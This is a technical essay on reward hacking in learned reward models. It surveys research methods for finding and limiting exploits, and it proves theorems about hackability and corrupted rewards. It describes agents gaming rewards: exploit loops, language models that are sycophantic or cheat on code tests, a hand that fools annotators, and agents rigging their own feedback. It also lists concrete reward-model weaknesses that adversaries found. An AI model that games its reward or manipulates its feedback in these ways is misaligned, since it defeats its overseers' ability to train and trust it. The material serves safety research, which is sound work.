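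Reward pits become easier to find as the agent falls into them more often, because they take up more of the pool of clips. Suppose that at 400,000 steps, 8% of episodes contain the loop. If these episodes last 400 steps each, while a delivery takes 100 and a dropped box ends the episode after 60, the loop accounts for about 21% of all steps. If the program draws clips at random, 38% of the pairs will include at least one clip of the loop. But when only one episode in 1,000 contained the loop, annotators would have had to judge about 150 pairs, on average, to see it once.

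The time needed to collect labels depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked at a pace that would produce 6,800 labels, the most used in any of the Atari runs, in about six to nine hours. An expert who needed ten minutes per judgement would take more than 1,100 hours to produce the same number.

Online feedback can correct an exploit only after the agent has produced it, which may be too late for a real robot. The labels also cover only the exploits that one agent found, so a new agent may find others.

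After refitting, the designer should score the four original trajectories again, because new labels can change the scores for other trajectories, and add the doorway loop as a fifth. It also makes sense to restart from the policy saved at 300,000 steps, before the loop took hold, because a policy that has learned an exploit can quickly return to it.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

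Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, looked for gaps before an agent could exploit them. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, usually learned from random behaviour. It uses this model to generate hypothetical trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels, each of which has a fixed reward.

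ReQueST makes up four kinds of trajectory. The first has the highest possible predicted reward, so the user can spot bad behaviour that scores well. The second has the lowest, which provides examples of danger. The third maximises disagreement within the ensemble, and the fourth is as different as possible from the trajectories that already have labels. In each case, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

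J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory serves its purpose and p is its probability under the environment model. A large λ keeps trajectories realistic, while a small one lets the search go further from familiar behaviour.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner, near the trap. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right into the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was good. The first reward-maximising trajectories therefore went to the upper right corner, where the user marked them as neutral. The final agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour never reached the goal in the final test, and fell into the trap 75% of the time.

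This test favoured ReQueST because real behaviour during training rarely came near the trap. When the starting point was the same in training and testing, labelling real behaviour worked as well or better. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did better even with the same conditions in training and testing, mainly because the other methods rarely showed the user a car leaving the road.

It is unclear how much the reward-maximising trajectories helped, since leaving them out did no harm in the navigation task as long as the other three kinds remained. The users were programs that knew the true reward, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the navigation model by hand. Learning a good enough model from random behaviour could be difficult in a complex visual environment.

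### Training an adversary against the reward model

For a language model, a search for gaps needs no environment model, because any text the model can write is a possible output. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second language model, the adversary, to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. To recognise bad answers automatically, they used another reward model. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the other one, the adversary receives

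R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise it receives a large penalty. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ was between 8 and 12. If λ is 10, an answer that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21 points, while an answer that scores 1 on both earns −9.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people compare 50 pairs of answers for each method. The judges found the adversary's answer worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Training a language model for too long against the same reward models produced such answers only 18% to 24% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts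 with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data and retrained it from scratch. Each pair marked an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, so no one had to label them. After two rounds of this, the adversary no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. In tests with a gold reward model, though, their best performance improved only slightly. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have shown the repair.

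More than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. Two rounds of the method took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The adversary can't find a gap that both reward models share, because a high R₂ more than cancels the gain from R₁.

### Auditing high scores

Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a separate network, called the Auditor, that estimates the probability that an answer deserves its high score. The Auditor receives the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score.

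The Auditor trains against a language model called the Hacker, which gets a higher reward for answers that score well and that the Auditor rates as genuine. The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred, as examples of genuine answers, and from Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from it in their activations, as examples of exploits. The program measures this difference by comparing both answers with one that people rejected.

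Designers then use the Auditor to train the final model on an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = score × Aᵏ

Here A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and k was 2 or 3. On high-scoring test answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored the two groups almost the same. With k = 2, an answer with the first value of A keeps 79% of its score, and an answer with the second keeps 4%. (The formula works only for positive scores, since moving a negative score towards zero would raise it.)

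Beigi and colleagues compared several defences on three language models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Sycophantic answers | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
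| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The model trained with the Auditor kept most of the benefits of ordinary training. It scored 78.6 for helpfulness, compared with 79.2 with ordinary training, and solved 38.4% of coding problems, compared with 37.1%.

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the difference between them suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond a supply of bad examples. But the Auditor is also frozen while the final model trains, so a policy might eventually get around it too. Beigi and colleagues expect it to resist this because it has already trained against an opponent trying to evade it.

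The Auditor also works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the length of answers from 347 tokens to 178 but reduced cheating on code only from 61% to 48%, while one trained on code reduced it to 20%. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help when the fault is in the preference data.

### Making the agent cautious

Designers can also leave unknown gaps in place and make the agent avoid uncertain rewards. One common rule for an ensemble of reward models is to average their scores and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three reward models score a familiar answer 3, 3 and 3, and a strange one 7, 6 and −1. The strange answer has the higher average, 4, but its standard deviation is about 3.6, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves it with 0.4, below the familiar answer's 3.

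This rule depends on the members making different mistakes. If each of five reward models had an independent 10% chance of overrating an exploit, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. But if the mistake comes from their shared labels, or from a type of behaviour missing from their shared data, all five will probably make it.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts quality. For ordinary answers, the correlation was −0.05, so a constant penalty for disagreement may add little but noise. For adversarial answers, it was −0.70. Disagreement therefore seems more useful for finding extreme cases than for adjusting every reward. They report that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. The ensemble in the table above fits this pattern, though it averaged the scores without penalising disagreement.

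Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, base the agent's caution on where its reward came from. They treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and not as a definition of the goal everywhere. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If r̃ is the reward function the designer chose and R is a possible true reward,

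P(r̃ given R) ∝ exp(β × average true return from following r̃ in training)

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one that the designer chose.

In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. After training, the robot encounters lava. It would have behaved the same way in training whether lava lost it 10 points, earned it 10 points or made no difference, so the designer's reward function is not evidence for any of these values over the others. The robot plans for the worst plausible case. If crossing two lava cells could lose it 20 points, a detour that loses 3 is the better choice.

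The same reasoning can prevent reward gaming. In another version, two sensors identify the terrain and always agree during training. Later, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a simple reward learned by linear regression from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions. Both robots did worse when a classifier first assigned each cell to one of the three known types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

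These experiments used small grids and rewards that were weighted sums of features. A cautious robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, unless it can ask the designer about them. The offset problem also applies here, because adding a constant to one of the plausible rewards can change which of them is the worst case, and therefore the robot's plan. Measuring each reward relative to typical behaviour in training worked best.

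### When a repair moves the agent to another gap

An agent that loses one exploit may turn to the next best, as the coding model did when researchers left one weakness open. The number of repairs needed depends on how many gaps earn the agent more reward than the task does. Suppose the reward model for the box-carrying robot has five pits, worth 90, 80, 70, 45 and 40 points, and delivering the box earns 50. The designer has to fix only the first three. If new labels also raised the return for a delivery to 75, fixing the first two would be enough. In practice, no one has a complete list of the pits, and each refit may create new ones.

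A failed search for exploits is therefore limited evidence that a reward model is safe. Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversary that stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this showed only that one search method could no longer find exploits. In the comparison above, a model trained with their method still cheated on 36% of coding tasks.

Repeated repairs can also fit the reward model too closely to one agent. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed rewards for driving agents, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. A reward adjusted this way may work only with the algorithm and length of training used during the adjustments, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer. Repairing a learned reward after each failure carries the same risk.

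### When the agent influences its own feedback

Online feedback may also let an agent influence what it will be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward is easier to earn. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can set its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

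A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact.

In a test on a small grid, an agent can collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move costs 0.1, and the mother's answer determines the correct career. In one version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Going straight to the money would earn 9.9 points, but the riggable agent first walks to the mother to ask, and earns 9.5. In another version, both parents would say "doctor". The riggable agent avoids them, because an answer would commit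 it to the less valuable goal. While the career is undecided, the agent values the money at 5 points, half its value to a banker, so it takes the money and expects a return of 4.9. Its true return is −0.1, because the money is worth nothing to a doctor and the move still costs 0.1.

A process can also go wrong without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each still has a probability of one half, so their average is unchanged, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

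Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts whether or not the agent asks her. The agent can still influence what people actually say, but it gains nothing by doing so. However, it is difficult to find out what people would have said. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and online feedback depends on people being able to modify it.

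The agents in these examples took into account how their actions would affect the reward they learned. An agent that only maximises the current output of its reward model, as the Atari agents did, doesn't do this, but training can still favour behaviour that misleads annotators, as it did with the simulated hand. Designers can limit the agent's influence by having a program choose the clips and annotators at random, so the agent can't decide when to ask or whom. The agent can still affect what appears in the clips, so annotators also need information it can't easily control, such as a second camera angle.

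## Whether a learned reward function can be made safe to optimise

Researchers disagree about whether better reward models could ever put an end to reward gaming. Leike and colleagues hold that designers can in principle solve the problem by improving the reward model, and call it one of the biggest open questions whether they can do so in practice. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, conclude that designers should treat learned rewards as aids to learning a policy, not as targets to optimise. (The paper also goes by the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

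A suitable reward function exists in principle if there is at least one history in which the agent behaves as its users want. The function rewards the agent every few steps, but only while its history belongs to the set of all such histories, which makes the desired behaviour optimal. For this to work in practice, Leike and colleagues add that a network must be able to represent the reward function, learn it from a feasible amount of feedback and generalise correctly, and that the agent must come close to the best policy.

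The two views differ on the last condition. A reward function can rank the best policy first and still rank the others wrongly, and an agent mostly follows those other policies during training. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider the whole ranking.

### Rewards that rank two policies differently

Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

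J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders by expected return. A tie under one reward function does not count as a conflict. Whether two reward functions are unhackable depends on the environment and on which policies are considered.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the robot's reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one of the eight possible choices of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

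Small differences in value can matter as much as missing rooms. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per room, while the owner values the attic at 1 point, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. There is still no conflict. Raising the kitchen's value to 3 points creates one, because the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, while the owner prefers the kitchen, at 3 points, to the other two rooms, at 2.5.

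Both sides of the dispute can be right. Suppose a robot earns 3 points for cleaning the attic and 1 each for the bedroom and kitchen. It earns the most by cleaning all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. But the attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together, so a robot that hasn't yet learned to clean all three may wrongly learn to clean only the attic first.

### Why stochastic policies always produce a conflict

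In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Many trained agents instead follow *stochastic* policies, which give each action a probability. Take the reward that omits only the kitchen, which caused no conflict before, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

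The learned reward ranks the first policy higher and the true reward ranks the second higher, so the two rewards are now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on the fact that returns are linear in visit frequencies. If F(s, a) is the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s, its return is

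J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

In the cleaning example, the frequencies are the probabilities a, b and k of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true return is a + b + k and the learned return is a + b. If a policy cleans each room half the time, raising a by 0.1 and lowering k by 0.2 increases the learned return by 0.1 but decreases the true return by 0.1.

The same step is possible for any two linear rankings that differ. Policies can be pictured as points on a map, with the return as the height of the ground. Because returns are linear, each reward makes the ground an even slope. If the two rewards' slopes face different directions, there is always a step that goes up one and down the other. No such step exists only when the slopes face the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

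The argument applies only if the set of policies contains an *open set*, a region in which every action probability can shift slightly either way. This region can be very small. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, nor does considering only policies that choose one action in each state at least 99% of the time, because both sets contain such a region.

### What changes with finitely many policies

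A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many of these policies, so they contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that, in this case, every true reward has a different reward that never conflicts with it. We can find one by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite and stopping when two policies that it ranked differently first tie. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so no pair has reversed at that point.

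*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the original theorem: the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the policies tie at once, and the reward no longer distinguishes any of them. The visit frequencies of two policies always lie on a line, so the theorem never applies to a set of just two. Any two rewards that distinguish between those policies rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

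The finite case offers designers little help. Some reward with a different ranking is guaranteed never to conflict with the true one, but a network fitted to human judgements may not find it. There may also be few such rewards. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For every ranking that a reward could produce, they could make only one of the six pairs of policies tie without making all four equal.

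### Faulty rewards and faulty world models

An agent that plans can also make bad choices because of errors in its *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Even if its reward is correct, a robot that underestimates how slippery a floor is may choose a fast route on which it would fall. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models *exploitable* if they lead to opposite rankings of some pair of policies under the same reward.

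The proof for rewards does not carry over directly, because returns are not linear in a world model's probabilities. A wrong prediction about one step also affects where the agent expects to be on every later step. The newer proof uses a weaker property, which is that for a fixed world model and reward, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities and so changes smoothly with them. If some small change in a policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, then making that change and making its opposite produces two policies that the models rank differently. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set of policies, the models must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument does not depend on why the returns differ, so it also covers faulty rewards and includes the earlier theorem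 as a special case.

The paper also considers how large the conflicts can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any state and action, measured as the total probability it assigns to the wrong outcomes. There is then no pair of policies on which the two models disagree by more than ε each, provided that 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

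An agent that looks further ahead needs a much more accurate model. Suppose a designer can tolerate conflicts of up to 10% of the highest possible return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest return is 10 and δ can be as large as 0.012. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest return is 100 and δ can be no larger than 0.0011.

If the learned reward is within e of the true reward on every step, any policy's return under the learned reward is within e/(1 − γ) of its true return, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy under the learned reward therefore has a true return at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 points out of a possible 100. A reward this accurate is reasonably safe to optimise, even though it is hackable. But e is the largest error in any state the agent could reach, and tests on comparison data measure something closer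 to an average.

### Low error and high regret

A learned reward function's largest error can be far greater than its average error. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) chose not to assume that the error is small in every state, because they were concerned with states that have high observed reward and little or no true reward. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They call such a reward *corrupted*, whether the cause is a bad specification, a broken sensor or tampering. They measure the damage by *regret*, how much less true reward an agent gets than a policy that knows the true reward.

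One theorem describes a case like the following. An agent can move to any of 1,000 states in one step and stay there. The true rewards are evenly spaced from 0.001 to 1, and the agent observes 998 of them correctly but sees the highest and lowest swapped. The average error is only 0.002 per state. The agent settles in the state that appears to be worth 1 and earns 0.001 per step instead of 1, a regret of 0.999.

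With n states and two errors of this kind, the regret is 1 − 1/n. Adding correctly scored states lowers the average error but raises the regret. Nearly all the regret comes from the overrated state, because the agent could still have earned 0.999 without the underrated one.

An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward usually does no better here. If it cannot learn which states are corrupted, it will still settle on whichever observed value seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupted state.

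### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

If designers know nothing about the errors, no agent can do well in every case. Everitt and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch* theorem, under which any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

For every possible world, the proof constructs a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so a state worth 0.8 is worth 0.2. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves identically in both, and if it earns 0.8 per step in one, it earns 0.2 in the other. If the best policy in each world earns 1 per step, the agent must fall at least 0.5 per step short of it in one of them. The robot in the shower can't tell whether showering is overrated or whether showering is rated correctly and baking cakes is overrated.

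The theorem allows for any error, including a reward that is wrong everywhere, so any claim of safety has to rest on an assumption about where the errors are or how many there can be. Human judgements are far more informative than this worst case, so the theorem isn't a reason to give up on learned rewards.

### Feedback from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, observations from other states can't correct it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a house robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether it should stand in the shower.

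Suppose the feedback is unreliable in at most q states. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it receives feedback about that state while in at least one state where feedback is known to be reliable, such as a laboratory, or while in more than 2q different states. If q is 2, five reports are enough, because at least three must be correct and the agent can go with the majority. If this holds for every state, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, its average regret approaches zero over time.

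Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations or stories about human behaviour could meet these conditions. Watching a person act often wouldn't, because their actions mainly reveal how they value the states they can soon reach.

Reward models trained on recorded clips already have some of this advantage, since annotators can judge a clip far from where the agent recorded it. But the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives the feedback, not on what the feedback is about. This assumption fails for the simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object, so a majority vote among annotators watching the same video wouldn't correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators' misjudgements probably call for a different analysis. They also assume a finite number of states, all of which the agent can visit, but a reward network has to extrapolate to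 states that no one has judged.

### Choosing at random among good options

If better feedback isn't available, designers can make the agent optimise less aggressively. In *quantilisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, the agent picks at random among options whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of picking the option with the highest observed reward.

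In the example with 1,000 states, a threshold of 0.955 leaves about 45 states to choose from. Even if both errors were false high scores, the agent would land on a correctly scored state at least 95% of the time and earn at least 0.955 per step there. For q corrupted states out of n, the regret with the best threshold is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

which is 0.087 here, compared with 0.999 for the agent that always takes the highest score. The guarantee requires that the agent can stay in any state it chooses and that high rewards are common, so that for example at least half of the states are worth 0.5 or more.

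Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. One faulty tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state. The figures are true rewards per step, averaged over 100 runs of a million steps:

| Good tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
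|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. Quantilisation did much better when there were two or more good tiles. With only one good tile, an even choice between it and the faulty tile should average 0.45, so the results of 0.13 and 0.05 suggest that the agents did not choose evenly. The averages also don't show how much individual runs can vary. An agent that picks one tile and stays there has either a good run or a bad one, and with four good tiles and one faulty tile, an even choice leads to a bad run one time in five.

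Reward pits make random choice among high-scoring policies harder to use, because many different policies can lead to the same pit. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this method that chooses among policies that earn their reward in different states, but it requires estimates for every possible policy, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

The threshold also has to be low enough to include good policies. In CoastRunners, circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so Everitt and colleagues expect a small sacrifice in reward to be enough. In the invented training log for the box-carrying robot, the loop earned 90 points and a delivery earned 50, so the threshold would have to be below 56% of the highest return.

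A language model's designer can choose at random among the highest-scoring 1% of the starting model's answers. An exploit that appears in one in 10,000 of the original answers can then appear in at most one in 100 of the chosen ones. This limits rare exploits but does much less against common faults such as unnecessary length.

### From a misranked pair to a failed training run

The hackability theorem proves that the learned reward function ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It doesn't show how much true reward could be lost or whether training will reach those policies.

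Optimising a hackable reward may cause only a negligible loss of true reward. If the true reward is 1 point for each of three rooms and the learned reward is 1, 1 and 0.999, the two are hackable on stochastic policies, but choosing the policy with the higher learned return can never lower the true return by more than 0.001 points. The definition of hackability does not distinguish this learned reward from one that permits a large loss. Skalse and colleagues write that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than their theorem. Elsewhere they call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

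Skalse and colleagues point out that complex behaviour with a high true reward and a low learned reward is not much of a concern, since a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change. Simple behaviour with the same mismatch is more worrying, because an agent may learn it early, which makes the reward model look reliable, and then abandon it as training continues.

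Experiments suggest that failures are common but not inevitable. Frozen reward models led to a collapse in three of nine Atari games. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others in which hand-built substitutes for the true reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Neither set is a random sample of reward functions, so the results don't give a general failure rate. They also apply only to the agents and amount of training used, because a reward function may seem safe only until an agent optimises it well enough to exploit its flaws. Skalse and colleagues report that a later project using HalfCheetah discovered a cartwheeling gait that scored so much higher than earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

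Leike and colleagues are therefore right that a sufficiently accurate reward model would solve the problem, but nobody can check the model's largest error across every state an agent might reach. The theorems support Skalse and colleagues' practical recommendation to learn the policy in a safe, controlled setting and validate it before deployment, but they don't support a general ban on optimising learned rewards.

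### What to require before training

A developer could reasonably ask for evidence about the worst errors an agent might find, as well as high accuracy on held-out comparisons. Ranking known trajectories and searching for exploits with an adversary both help provide that evidence. Neither can rule out every gap, so the developer should also decide in advance how much loss is acceptable and limit training accordingly.

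With a time limit, a developer can calculate the most false reward an agent could collect from a useless loop. If the reward model overrates the loop by at most 0.1 per step, a 400-step episode limits the false reward to 40 points, so finishing the task is worth more if it earns 50. The 0.1 is an estimate, so the developer needs a wide margin.

The developer should also choose the held-out measure of success before training starts, and set a rule for when to stop if it falls.

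Testing the finished policy is easier than certifying the reward model, because the test involves one policy instead of all possible ones. If 300 randomly chosen episodes contain no exploit, the developer can be about 95% confident that the policy exploits the reward in fewer than 1% of episodes. This result applies only to the tested conditions and assumes that evaluators can recognise an exploit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million episodes without an exploit. A new agent, longer training or a new environment would require new tests.

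Leike and colleagues argue that complete trust in a system is neither possible nor necessary, and that confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones is enough. That standard is sensible for an agent that plays video games or recommends music, but too weak for a robot that could injure someone on its first attempt at an exploit. Developers should train such a robot only in simulation until something other than the learned reward, such as a physical limit on its speed and force, prevents the injury.
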